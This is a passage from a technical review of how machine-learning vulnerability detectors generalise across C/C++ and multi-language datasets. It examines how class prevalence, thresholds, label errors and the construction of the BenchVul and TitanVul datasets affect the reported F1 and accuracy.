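|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign → BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Devign → BigVul | GraphCodeBERT | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Devign → BigVul | UniXcoder | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
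| BigVul → Devign | CodeBERT | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| BigVul → Devign | GraphCodeBERT | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| BigVul → Devign | UniXcoder | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

The reported gains reach 200%, but the scores remain very low. On BigVul, models trained on Devign have an F1 that is at best slightly higher than flagging every function would give. The larger gains on Devign could come from flagging more functions without distinguishing vulnerable ones from safe ones any better. Because 46% of Devign's functions are vulnerable, flagging 14% of all functions at random instead of 4% would also raise F1 from 0.07 to 0.21.

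## How far scores fall on other datasets, and how much class balance explains

A detector that catches 80% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.84 on a test set where half the functions are vulnerable, but 0.24 on one where 2% are. The share of vulnerable functions varies widely between published datasets, with 46% in Devign's released data and 0.12% in Real-Vul's test set. A lower F1 on a second dataset may therefore be due to class balance, worse detection or both.

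### Scores that depend on prevalence

Let *r* be the detector's recall, *f* its false alarm rate (the share of safe functions it flags) and π the prevalence. The detector correctly flags a share π*r* of all functions and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)*f*, so

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

F1 = 2π*r* / (π + π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

The table applies these formulas to the detector above.

| Prevalence | Recall | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
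|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 2% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Accuracy rises as F1 falls because this detector classifies safe functions correctly more often than vulnerable ones, and their share of the test set grows. The Matthews correlation coefficient also depends on prevalence, and falls from 0.70 in the first row to 0.31 in the last.

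Prevalence does not affect recall or the false alarm rate, because each is calculated from only one class. It also does not affect AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random vulnerable function a higher probability than a random safe one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and does not depend on the threshold. Ding and colleagues propose another measure that prevalence does not affect, the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S), which is the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when its threshold lets it flag at most 0.5% of safe ones. All these measures can still change if one test set's functions are harder to classify than another's.

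Prevalence depends heavily on how researchers collect the data. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists two sets of functions from the same project, FFmpeg. Vulnerable functions make up 51% of the set from Devign and 3.7% of the set from the Lin2018 dataset. The detector above would have an F1 of 0.84 on the first and 0.36 on the second. At one vulnerability per 500 functions, the rate Guo and colleagues give as an example for experienced C developers, its F1 would be 0.03.

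Comparing F1 scores between papers can mislead when their datasets differ in class balance. Safdar and colleagues say that their lowest score for UniXcoder, 0.648 on balanced synthetic code, is far above the best earlier results on unfamiliar code, and they cite Chen and colleagues' 0.094 on unseen projects. But flagging everything as vulnerable would score about 0.67 on the synthetic code and 0.07 on Chen and colleagues' unseen projects.

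### How the threshold matters

A detector's threshold can also be wrong for a new dataset. Suppose a model's probabilities are accurate on its training data, and the new dataset differs only in the prevalence of vulnerable functions. To correct the model's odds that a function is vulnerable, *p* / (1 − *p*), we multiply them by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones. From a dataset that is 6% vulnerable to one that is 46% vulnerable, this ratio is (0.46 / 0.54) / (0.06 / 0.94) = 13.3. A predicted probability of 0.30 should then be 0.85, but a detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5 labels the function safe. From 46% to 6%, a predicted probability of 0.60 should be 0.10, but the same threshold flags the function as vulnerable.

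The usual remedy is to try many thresholds on the validation set and keep the best one. Guo and colleagues describe this as simple but sensitive to changes in the data, since a threshold that suits one dataset may not suit the next. In *VulnBench*, Norton, Eyers and Liesaputra (2026) tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 for several code language models on eight datasets. Tuning raised F1 for every combination of model and dataset, with a median gain of 0.082 and a largest gain of 0.542, which the abstract reports as an improvement of up to 54%.

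Tuning can raise F1 without improving detection. If a detector cannot distinguish vulnerable functions from safe ones, it gets its best F1 at a threshold that flags every function. On ICVul, a dataset built from fixing commits, the highest F1 of any tuned model in VulnBench was 0.586. In the version of ICVul that Lu and Lagaisse use, 41% of functions are vulnerable, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.58.

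F1 can also understate how useful a detector is. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tests the detector VulnLens on 500 functions, half of them vulnerable, from a dataset it was not trained on. The table compares it with two general-purpose language models.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| VulnLens | 0.664 | 0.658 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.588 | 0.458 |
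| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.498 | 0.580 |
| Flag everything | 0.500 | 0.667 |

VulnLens is right about two-thirds of the time, but its F1 is slightly lower than the F1 from flagging every sample as vulnerable. Gemini also has a higher F1 than DeepSeek, even though Gemini's accuracy is no better than random guessing. For this reason, *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* treats accuracy as the main measure on balanced data, and *AEGIS* (2026) reports the false alarm rate alongside F1.

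### The 2020 study: falls of 73% and 54%

In 2020, Chakraborty and colleagues tested four published detectors on their ReVeal dataset and on the Devign data from FFmpeg and QEMU. When they used the detectors as originally trained, F1 was about 73% lower on average than in the original papers. After they retrained the detectors on the new data, it was still about 54% lower. These falls are relative, so a drop from 0.85 to 0.12 counts as 86%. The table shows some of the scores, along with the score from flagging everything, calculated from the share of vulnerable code in each dataset.

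| Detector | Published F1 | ReVeal, as trained | ReVeal, retrained | Devign data, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 0.854 | 0.122 | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| SySeVR | 0.852 | 0.104 | 0.303 | 0.560 |
| Russell et al., trained on Juliet | 0.840 | 0.112 | 0.152 | 0.456 |
| Devign | 0.733 | 0.167 | 0.299 | 0.572 |
| Flag everything | – | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

None of the detectors in the second column beats flagging everything. A fifth detector, which Russell and colleagues trained on Draper, a dataset of real code, does slightly better at 0.237.

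The 54% figure compares detectors retrained on one part of the new dataset and tested on another with detectors trained and tested on their original data, so it doesn't measure generalisation. The original data were probably easier, since 62% to 69% of the prepared samples behind the first three published scores were duplicates. The average also includes Devign, for which the dataset stayed the same. Devign's published score of 0.733 comes from the FFmpeg and QEMU data. Chakraborty and colleagues could not obtain the original program, and their own version reached only 0.572 on the same data.

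The 73% figure reflects a change in class balance as well as a change of dataset. Devign shows how much class balance can matter. On its own data, where 45% of functions are vulnerable, the rebuilt detector had a recall of 63%, and its precision implies a false alarm rate of about 45%. If both rates stayed the same on ReVeal, where 9% of functions are vulnerable, its F1 would be about 0.21. The measured F1 was 0.167. Class balance therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.41 fall, mainly because the detector was already poor at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones on its own data.

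The same calculation is unreliable for VulDeePecker and SySeVR, which were designed to classify program slices. Their published rates on the Devign data imply that 9% to 11% of the test items were vulnerable when the detectors were tested without retraining, but about 45% when they were tested after retraining. The researchers must have prepared the code differently for the two tests, which changed the test set.

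### Real-Vul: up to 91 points

DeepWukong's F1 fell 91 points, from 0.93 to 0.02, the largest fall in the Real-Vul study by the second team listed as Chakraborty and colleagues. But the two scores come from different models. The team trained and tested the first on SARD, a collection of mostly artificial programs, and trained the second on BigVul before testing it on Real-Vul. The training data, test code and class balance all changed between the two.

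LineVul gives a cleaner comparison, because the team tested the same trained model on both BigVul and Real-Vul. Its F1 fell from 0.90 on BigVul to 0.02 on Real-Vul, although its recall rose from 84% to 90%. The share of vulnerable samples fell from about 5.8% to 0.12%, and the false alarm rate rose from about 0.2% to about 12%. F1 would have been about 0.47 if only the share of vulnerable samples had changed, and about 0.46 if only recall and the false alarm rate had changed. Class balance therefore explains about half of the fall, and the change in recall and false alarms explains the other half.

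LineVul wrongly flagged 114,629 functions, which is a serious failure in itself. Unlike BigVul, Real-Vul includes whole codebases, so LineVul was tested on a kind of code that was rare in its training data. The team calls functions without a known flaw "uncertain" instead of safe, since some may have unreported flaws.

LineVul had probably seen most of Real-Vul's vulnerable functions in training, so the rise in recall is probably not a sign of generalisation. Real-Vul takes those functions from BigVul, and LineVul trained on a random 80% of BigVul. The reported AUC of 0.58 is inconsistent with the reported recall and accuracy. A detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.11, the rate its accuracy implies, must have an AUC of at least 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.80.

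In another experiment, the team trained LineVul on a balanced sample of Real-Vul and tested it on both datasets.

| Test set | Recall | False alarm rate | Prevalence | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Vul | 99% | 1% | 0.12% | 0.20 |
| BigVul | 69% | 11% | 45% | 0.75 |

LineVul's F1 was higher on BigVul only because vulnerable functions were far more common in that test set. It caught fewer vulnerable functions there and raised false alarms on a larger share of safe ones. The Real-Vul team instead takes the higher F1 as a sign that older datasets overestimate performance. The false alarm rates and the BigVul prevalence are calculated from the published scores.

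The near-perfect recall on Real-Vul may also be due to how the dataset was assembled. The vulnerable functions come from BigVul's files, and the others come from fresh copies of each project, so small differences in formatting could reveal the label.

The balance of the training data also affects scores. When the team trained LineVul on all of Real-Vul's training data, where vulnerable functions are rare, it had an accuracy of 99% on the test set but an F1 of 0. F1 rose to 0.20 when the team balanced the training data by discarding safe functions, and to 0.46 when they instead added vulnerable examples made by inserting code that never runs.

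### PrimeVul: from 0.683 to 0.031

In their most quoted result, Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters, on BigVul and measured an F1 of 0.683 on BigVul's test set and 0.031 on PrimeVul's. They also trained a copy on PrimeVul. The recall figures in the table are calculated from the published accuracy, F1 and prevalence.

| Trained on → tested on | F1 | Recall | VD-S (share missed) |
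|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul → BigVul | 0.683 | 71% | 69.1% |
| BigVul → PrimeVul | 0.031 | 2% | 96.8% |
| PrimeVul → PrimeVul | 0.181 | 12% | 89.6% |

Class balance explains little of this fall. About 5.8% of functions are vulnerable in this version of BigVul, compared with 2.7% in PrimeVul's test set. If StarCoder2 had kept its recall and false alarm rate, its F1 would have dropped only to about 0.56.

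The PrimeVul test is also harder, since even a model trained on PrimeVul scores only about 0.18 on it. PrimeVul's cleaner labels, lack of copies and split by date could explain the fall from 0.56 to that score. The remaining fall of 0.15 comes from training on BigVul instead of PrimeVul, and is the part that best fits poor generalisation. These shares are approximate, because the two training sets also differ in size and in their proportion of vulnerable functions.

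The threshold made the result look worse. On PrimeVul, the BigVul-trained model flagged so few functions that it found only about 12 of the 695 vulnerable ones. VD-S avoids this problem because its threshold is set separately for each test set. With those thresholds, the model caught 31% of vulnerable functions on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The drop is still large, but the model did slightly better than chance on PrimeVul. Its F1 does not show this, because it is below the 0.05 that flagging every function would give.

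Ding and colleagues also checked whether the shortage of vulnerable examples held back training. They retrained UniXcoder on PrimeVul, making the penalty for missing a vulnerability up to 40 times as heavy. F1 rose slightly, but VD-S stayed around 90%, and the model more often flagged both a vulnerable function and its repaired version. They conclude that class imbalance isn't the cause of the poor results, but this applies to imbalance in the training data. The share of vulnerable functions in the test set still affects every F1 score.

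### Three datasets with similar class balance

The easiest way to rule out class balance is to compare datasets with the same share of vulnerable functions. Curto, Giordano and Indelicato (2025), in *Addressing the C/C++ Vulnerability Datasets Limitation*, used versions of BigVul, DiverseVul and MegaVul in which 5.1% to 5.8% of functions are vulnerable. They trained CodeBERTa, an 84-million-parameter language model, on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other two combined.

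| Trained on | F1, own test set | F1, other two datasets | Recall, own → other | False alarm rate, own → other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.834 | 0.142 | 86% → 9% | 1.2% → 0.8% |
| DiverseVul | 0.285 | 0.462 | 42% → 40% | 9.2% → 2.0% |
| MegaVul | 0.498 | 0.388 | 45% → 52% | 1.9% → 7.2% |

One passage in the paper describes training on two datasets and testing on one, which is the reverse of the arrangement in the table. The published rates imply class shares that match the table.

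The BigVul model's fall of 0.69 can't be due to class balance. Its threshold is also an unlikely cause, because the false alarm rates on the two test sets are similar, but recall is 86% on one and 9% on the other. The paper gives AUC values of 0.92 and 0.54, but in every row the AUC matches the average of recall and one minus the false alarm rate, so these values measure performance at a single threshold and not how well the model ranks functions.

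When Curto and colleagues held out whole BigVul projects for testing, F1 fell only from 0.834 to 0.799. Whatever the model learned from BigVul therefore works on new BigVul projects but not on other datasets. This pattern would result from clues in how BigVul collects and labels functions, which are the same in every project, but not from project-specific names and coding style.

The other two rows are weaker evidence of good generalisation. The three datasets contain 824,256 functions in total, but only 599,991 remained after Curto and colleagues merged them and removed exact duplicates. Some of those duplicates are shared between datasets, so the DiverseVul model may have scored better on the other two partly because its training data included some of their functions.

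### Four detectors on four datasets

Lu and Lagaisse ran the broadest comparison of this kind. They trained Devign, ReVeal, LineVul and VulBERTa (a language model pretrained on C and C++) separately on the Juliet, Devign, BigVul and ICVul datasets, then tested every trained model on all four. They removed duplicates within each dataset and used the same test functions for every model. The table shows LineVul's F1 scores. The last row uses class shares inferred from LineVul's results.

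| Trained on | Juliet | Devign | BigVul | ICVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 0.945 | 0.540 | 0.107 | 0.512 |
| Devign | 0.531 | 0.601 | 0.093 | 0.559 |
| BigVul | 0 | 0.019 | 0.91 | 0.131 |
| ICVul | 0.313 | 0.583 | 0.118 | 0.517 |
| Flag everything | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The 0.91 on BigVul may have been taken from LineVul's own paper, which reports the same score. It is the only result in the original table given as a whole percentage. The Real-Vul team reran the experiment and measured 0.90, so the source of the 0.91 makes little difference.

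The Juliet-trained model does no better than flagging everything (last row) on Devign, ICVul or BigVul, even though it keeps more than half its score on the first two. Of the 24 cross-dataset scores for LineVul and ReVeal, only three are above the score for flagging everything, all on BigVul and each by less than 0.02.

Some detectors score about the same as flagging every function, even when they are trained and tested on the same dataset. ReVeal's F1 in this setting is 0.638 on Devign, where flagging everything scores about 0.63, and 0.582 on ICVul, where flagging everything scores 0.58 to 0.59. ReVeal flagged 97% of the vulnerable functions and 90% of the safe ones on Devign, and 95% of both on ICVul.

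Recall and the false alarm rate, calculated from the published scores, allow a comparison that doesn't depend on prevalence. The two are equal for a detector that guesses at random. The table gives LineVul's recall, then its false alarm rate.

| Trained on | Juliet | Devign | BigVul | ICVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 94% / 3% | 66% / 65% | 78% / 75% | 75% / 76% |
| Devign | 95% / 95% | 55% / 24% | 81% / 93% | 99% / 99% |
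| BigVul | 0% / 0.1% | 1% / 0.5% | 86% / 0.2% | 8% / 11% |
| ICVul | 22% / 12% | 81% / 82% | 72% / 63% | 76% / 76% |

In nine of the twelve cross-dataset tests, the two rates are within 3 percentage points of each other. The ICVul-trained model does somewhat better than guessing on Juliet and BigVul, and the Devign-trained model does worse than guessing on BigVul. A generalisation gap means little when the self-testing score is at chance level. For example, LineVul trained on ICVul has a higher F1 on Devign than on ICVul, but it has no measurable skill on either.

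Class balance cannot explain LineVul's failures. The Juliet-trained model had an F1 of 0.540 on Devign and 0.107 on BigVul. If it had kept its recall and false alarm rate from Juliet, those scores would have been about 0.95 and 0.78. Class balance alone should have raised the BigVul-trained model's F1 on the other three datasets, because vulnerable functions are more common in all of them.

A badly placed threshold could explain some of the results. Any detector flags almost everything at a low enough threshold and almost nothing at a high enough one, so a detector with results such as 99% / 99% or 1% / 0.5% might still separate the classes at another threshold. Lu and Lagaisse don't report AUC, which would help show whether it could. But a badly placed threshold does not explain 66% / 65%, where the detector flags about two-thirds of each class.

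Thresholds can also fail for reasons other than prevalence, as they do for the Devign-trained model. Devign and ICVul have similar shares of vulnerable functions, so by the odds calculation above, the model's probabilities should barely change. But the model flags about 38% of functions on Devign and 99% on ICVul, because something about ICVul's code pushes almost every probability above the threshold.

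How researchers prepare the code matters for some of the other detectors. Devign and VulBERTa discard part of BigVul before training, which leaves even fewer vulnerable examples. When trained and tested on BigVul, VulBERTa has an accuracy of 0.944 and an F1 of 0.002, so it flags almost nothing. Norton and colleagues point out that some function names in Juliet contain the word "bad", so a model can read the label from the name unless researchers remove the word. This could inflate self-testing scores on Juliet, and the clue would be useless on any other dataset.

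Lu and Lagaisse say that their experiment cannot isolate one cause, because the code, labels, projects, dataset size and class balance all change together. Comparing recall with the false alarm rate removes the effect of class balance. Errors in the test labels are not enough to explain the remaining drop. Based on Risse and colleagues' audit, a detector that flagged exactly the real flaws in Devign would have a recall of 47%, but LineVul trained on BigVul has a recall of 1%. On Juliet, where the labels are reliable, it finds no vulnerable functions, although Juliet's short artificial programs look very different from BigVul's code.

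## The BenchVul study: eight training sets, one separate benchmark

When a detector trained on one dataset does badly on another, errors in the second dataset's labels may partly explain the result. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by testing every model on BenchVul, a manually checked benchmark. They trained language models on eight datasets, including their own, TitanVul. Half of BenchVul's functions are vulnerable and half are their patched versions, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

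The team presented the study at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026. The conference version gives separate accuracy figures for BenchVul's real cases and its synthetic ones, which AI models wrote.

| Training data | Self-testing | BenchVul, real cases | BenchVul, synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.703 | 0.493 | – |
| TitanVul | 0.590 | 0.881 | 0.785 |
| TitanVul plus synthetic examples | – | 0.932 | – |

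BigVul produced the highest self-testing accuracy, but the model trained on it did no better than guessing on real BenchVul cases. Anyone who chose a training set by self-testing would have picked BigVul over TitanVul and ended up with the worse detector. Unexpectedly, the model trained on TitanVul did far better on BenchVul than on held-out TitanVul data, with a generalisation gap of −0.291.

At least one of the older datasets did much better than BigVul. The team reports that TitanVul beat the next-best training set by 5.3% on real cases and 11.8% on synthetic ones. If these are relative gains, like the 5.8% they give for the rise from 0.881 to 0.932, the next-best scores were about 0.84 and 0.70.

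### Building the benchmark

BenchVul covers MITRE's 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous types of weakness. It has 50 vulnerable functions and their 50 patched versions for each type, so rare types count as much as common ones. One rare type is hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), such as a password written into the source code. The public datasets that the team merged had only 21 examples of it, compared with about 3,500 of improper input validation (CWE-20).

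The real cases are vulnerable–patched pairs from seven public datasets: BigVul, CleanVul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul, PrimeVul, SafeCoder, and VulnPatchPairs. Li and colleagues removed repeated pairs and updated the recorded weakness types from the NVD, correcting 12,127 entries in total. Only 43% of DiverseVul's types and 75% of PrimeVul's had matched the current records. They then used a language model to discard changes that seemed unrelated to security, which left fewer pairs for people to check.

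Where real cases ran short, the team wrote new ones with a method they call Realistic Vulnerability Generation. It gives a language model four roles in turn:

1. The first role invents an application and a way to attack it.
2. The next writes code for that application with a subtle flaw, and adds comments that describe what the code should do without mentioning the flaw.
3. An auditor role finds the flaw and writes a secure version, with comments that explain each change.
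4. A reviewer role compares the two versions and confirms that the flaw is present in one and absent from the other.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the pairs, and another model, GPT-4o, checked them independently.

People then checked that every pair, real or synthetic, showed a genuine vulnerability, made sense within a single function, and had the right weakness type. Seven researchers reviewed a random sample of 275 of the resulting pairs and judged that 253 (92%, with a sampling margin of about 3 points) met all three criteria. Errors at this rate do little harm to the benchmark. If neither function in a faulty pair is vulnerable, a perfect detector labels both safe and matches one of the two recorded labels, so 8% faulty pairs would limit its accuracy to 0.96.

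Li and colleagues required that a reader be able to understand each pair's fix from the function alone, which is easier with both versions to compare. This is a different test from recognising a vulnerability, so it doesn't contradict the audit by Risse and colleagues, who found no vulnerable function that a reader could recognise from its code alone. A detector receives one version at a time, so some BenchVul cases may still depend on code it can't see.

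BenchVul's exact size is uncertain. Fifty pairs for each of 25 types would make 1,250, but Li and colleagues describe it as having more than 1,000. It may cover fewer than 25 types, because they say in the notes accompanying the data that they removed ambiguous or overlapping types from MITRE's list.

### Building the training set

TitanVul comes from the same seven public datasets, which the team had reduced to 100,745 pairs by cleaning. After merging them, the team again gave a language model several roles. An auditor reads the code change, commit message and weakness type, then argues that the change does or doesn't fix a vulnerability. A critic looks for mistakes in the auditor's reasoning. A third role weighs both arguments and scores how likely the change is to be a security fix, from 0 to 3.

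Finally, the team removed any TitanVul pair that also appeared in BenchVul. TitanVul has 38,548 pairs according to the conference version of the paper. The earlier preprint gives 38,863 in its abstract and 35,045 in its method description.

The team randomly split each training set into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They trained six language models with this split, for up to 50 passes through the data, and kept the best-performing version of each.

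### The preprint results and a large correction

The preprint is more detailed than the conference abstract, but its figures are older. The table shows the results for UniXcoder, which usually scored highest. "Valid" is the share of a dataset's pairs that earlier audits, cited by Li and colleagues, accepted as correct vulnerability fixes. The self-testing figures for DiverseVul and PrimeVul come from the first version of the preprint.

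| Training set | Pairs after cleaning | Valid | Self-testing | BenchVul, first version | BenchVul, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 10,281 | 25% | 0.776 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 11,260 | 36% | 0.595 | 0.523 | 0.523 |
| CVEfixes | 17,235 | 52% | 0.713 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| DiverseVul | 13,964 | 60% | 0.641 | 0.402 | 0.62 |
| PrimeVul | 4,704 | 86% | 0.567 | 0.337 | 0.64 |
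| CleanVul | 42,063 | 91% | 0.665 | 0.695 | 0.69 |
| SafeCoder | 1,238 | – | 0.713 | 0.716 | 0.71 |
| TitanVul | 38,863 | – | 0.584 | 0.767 | 0.767 |

The first version of the paper, released in July 2025, reported some results below random guessing and drops of up to 40.6%, which was PrimeVul's relative fall from 0.567 to 0.337. In the revised version of August 2025, PrimeVul's accuracy on BenchVul is 0.64 and DiverseVul's is 0.62. The largest drop in the revised abstract is 33%, for BigVul.

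The corrected accuracies are close to 1 minus the original ones, which is 0.663 for PrimeVul and 0.598 for DiverseVul. Swapping the vulnerable and patched labels in those two training sets would produce this pattern. A model that learned the reversed labels would still do well in self-testing, where the test labels are reversed too, but would do worse than guessing on BenchVul. The team may instead have changed the data or the training. Either way, the original scores for these two datasets are poor evidence that detectors generalise badly.

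BigVul's score still fell after the correction. The 33% drop is relative to the self-testing score and understates the loss, because guessing would get half of the answers right. UniXcoder's advantage over guessing fell from 0.276 to 0.019, a loss of 93%. On BenchVul it flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions but also about 87% of the patched ones, judging by its published precision.

The difference in programming languages explains little of this. BigVul contains only C and C++ code, while BenchVul covers many languages. But even on BenchVul's 230 C and C++ pairs, the model trained on BigVul scored 0.552, while the one trained on TitanVul scored 0.730. The BigVul-trained model flagged 99% of the vulnerable functions in these pairs and 88% of the patched versions.

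Accuracy also varied by weakness type. UniXcoder trained on TitanVul had accuracies from 0.58 on memory used after the program has released it (CWE-416) to 0.93 on two kinds of injection attack. Trained on BigVul, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.61. Li and colleagues interpret accuracies below 0.50 as a failure to learn reliable patterns for those weakness types. But each type has only about 100 test functions, so each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish 0.49 from 0.52.

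TitanVul's advantage also depends on the model. In the first version of the preprint, three of the six models did better on BenchVul when trained on SafeCoder than when trained on TitanVul, although SafeCoder is about one-thirtieth the size.

| Model | TitanVul, self-testing | TitanVul → BenchVul | SafeCoder, self-testing | SafeCoder → BenchVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.637 | 0.604 |
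| GraphCodeBERT | 0.515 | 0.560 | 0.666 | 0.648 |
| GPT-2 | 0.538 | 0.600 | 0.582 | 0.553 |
| UniXcoder | 0.584 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.583 | 0.788 | 0.681 | 0.671 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.583 | 0.654 | 0.664 | 0.683 |

CodeBERT seems to have learned almost nothing from TitanVul. It flagged only 2.4% of BenchVul's vulnerable functions.

Li and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their claim that larger models need high-quality data to show their strength. They base it on DeepSeek-Coder, which beat the smaller UniXcoder when both were trained on TitanVul, but not when both were trained on most of the other datasets. DeepSeek-Coder's lead of 0.021 is no larger than the sampling margin, and Llama, which has more than twice as many parameters as DeepSeek-Coder, did worse than both.

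### Why a model might do better on the separate benchmark

At least four of the eight training sets, including TitanVul, had a negative generalisation gap, meaning that accuracy was higher on BenchVul than in self-testing, though SafeCoder's increase was only 0.003. Any explanation should therefore account for the other sets as well as TitanVul.

Errors in the self-testing labels could hide a detector's real accuracy. Suppose the detector's true accuracy is *a* and each test label is wrong with probability *r*, whichever class the function belongs to. The detector matches the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong, so

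measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r* = *a* + *r*(1 − 2*a*)

If the true accuracy on TitanVul were 0.881, as on BenchVul's real cases, a measured accuracy of 0.590 would need

*r* = (0.881 − 0.590) / (2 × 0.881 − 1) = 0.38

So 38% of TitanVul's labels would have to be wrong. When a commit fixes no vulnerability, its old and new versions are usually both safe, so only one of the pair's two labels is wrong. About 76% of the pairs would therefore have to be faulty.

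That is implausible for a filtered dataset. The validity rates in the table, weighted by the number of pairs, suggest that about 34% of the pairs were faulty before filtering. This estimate leaves out SafeCoder, which has no published rate. Even if all of these faulty pairs had stayed in, the measured accuracy would be about 0.75. Label errors can therefore explain part of the difference between 0.881 and 0.590, but probably less than half.

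BenchVul's cases are probably easier. Its reviewers kept only pairs whose fix made sense within one function, while TitanVul's filter mainly judged whether a change was a security fix. A change can pass that test even if nobody could spot the flaw without seeing the rest of the program. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, an AI model judged that 72% of vulnerable functions needed outside evidence. If that share also applied to TitanVul's pairs, and the detector guessed on those and had an accuracy of 0.881 on the rest, its overall accuracy would be

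0.28 × 0.881 + 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.61

This is close to the measured 0.590. The calculation is rough, because the 72% comes from different code and BenchVul may also contain functions that need outside context. But it shows that a difference in difficulty is large enough to explain the result.

SafeCoder's score also suggests that BenchVul is fairly easy. UniXcoder labeled 72% of BenchVul's functions correctly after training on 70% of SafeCoder, which is fewer than 900 pairs. With so few examples spread over many kinds of flaw, the model may have learned a simple difference between vulnerable and patched code, such as whether a function checks its input. Such a check is often relevant to the flaw, so this isn't necessarily a shortcut, but it is less than a full analysis of the code.

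The team's data split may also have lowered the self-testing scores. If the random split treated functions individually, the other version of a test function would land in training 70% of the time, and its opposite label could mislead the detector. BenchVul would not have this problem, because the team removed its pairs from the training data. This effect alone could lower accuracy from 0.881 to 0.590 only if accuracy on the affected functions fell to about 0.47. That is possible after 50 passes through the data, but BigVul and SafeCoder have the same paired structure and much higher self-testing scores. For the explanation to hold, those datasets would need some consistent difference between old and new versions that outweighs the effect.

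### How independent BenchVul is

BenchVul's real cases come from the same datasets as the training data. The team checked for overlap by comparing the text of functions, ignoring spacing. This removes exact copies but would miss a fix copied to another release with one line changed. If a commit repairs three functions, one could also end up in BenchVul and the other two in TitanVul. BenchVul's real cases are therefore closer to a carefully chosen held-out set for TitanVul than to independently collected data.

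BenchVul is also more independent of some training sets than others. Reviewers kept only valid pairs, so BenchVul probably took more cases from datasets with many valid pairs. By the rates in the table, CleanVul has about 58% of all the valid pairs and BigVul about 4%. VulnPatchPairs records no weakness types, so it probably supplied few cases to a benchmark organised by type. The models trained on BigVul and VulnPatchPairs also had the lowest accuracies on BenchVul. The benchmark was largely unlike their training data but resembled CleanVul and TitanVul.

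BenchVul and TitanVul also share a selection method, in which a language model screened candidate changes and kept those that looked like security fixes. If that model favoured fixes that add an obvious check, a detector trained on TitanVul would learn to look for such checks, which would raise its score on BenchVul. Human review would not remove this bias, because a genuine fix with an obvious check meets all three criteria.

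TitanVul did not supply the synthetic cases, so the accuracy of 0.785 on them is better evidence that its model generalises than the accuracy on real cases, which is about 0.10 higher. Shared sources could explain the difference, but the synthetic code may also be harder or unlike code from real projects. However, the auditor role adds comments to the patched synthetic functions that explain what it fixed. Unless the team removed those comments before testing, a detector could recognise some patched functions from the comments alone.

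A stricter split might give lower scores. The CodeBERT model that Ievtushenko and colleagues trained on pairs drawn partly from TitanVul reached an accuracy of only 0.517 on unseen projects. This doesn't directly contradict the BenchVul results, because CodeBERT also failed on BenchVul after training on TitanVul. To test whether UniXcoder generalises or benefits from having seen the same projects in training, somebody would have to train it on TitanVul without any project that appears in BenchVul.

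### Adding synthetic training data

The team also used its generator to add 100 vulnerable examples of each weakness type to the TitanVul training set. In the preprint, this raised UniXcoder's accuracy on the whole of BenchVul from 0.767 to 0.874, and its F1 from 0.752 to 0.876. The synthetic training examples did not duplicate any in BenchVul, but the same generator produced both, so a model could score higher by learning the generator's style, including any telltale comments.

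The problem is clearest for hard-coded credentials, where accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.83. The merged public data had only 21 examples, so at least 29 of BenchVul's 50 vulnerable functions of this type must be synthetic. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to having more examples of a rare weakness, but it could equally come from training and testing on code from the same source.

The conference result is more convincing because it covers only real cases. Synthetic examples raised accuracy on these from 0.881 to 0.932, a gain that familiarity with the generator's style cannot easily explain. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how many of BenchVul's cases are real. With 500, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.6 points, less than the 5.1-point gain. Synthetic examples therefore seem to help on real code, but about half as much as the preprint's overall figure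 suggests.

### Whether cleaner labels lead to better generalisation

Li and colleagues claim that datasets with more valid pairs produce models that generalise better. In the revised preprint, accuracy on BenchVul rises with validity across the six datasets with a published validity rate, from about 0.52 for BigVul and VulnPatchPairs to 0.69 for CleanVul. The correlation is about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

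The claim depends heavily on the correction to the preprint, which changed the accuracies for PrimeVul and DiverseVul, two of only six data points. The correlation is almost perfect with the corrected figures, which are probably right, but about zero with the original ones.

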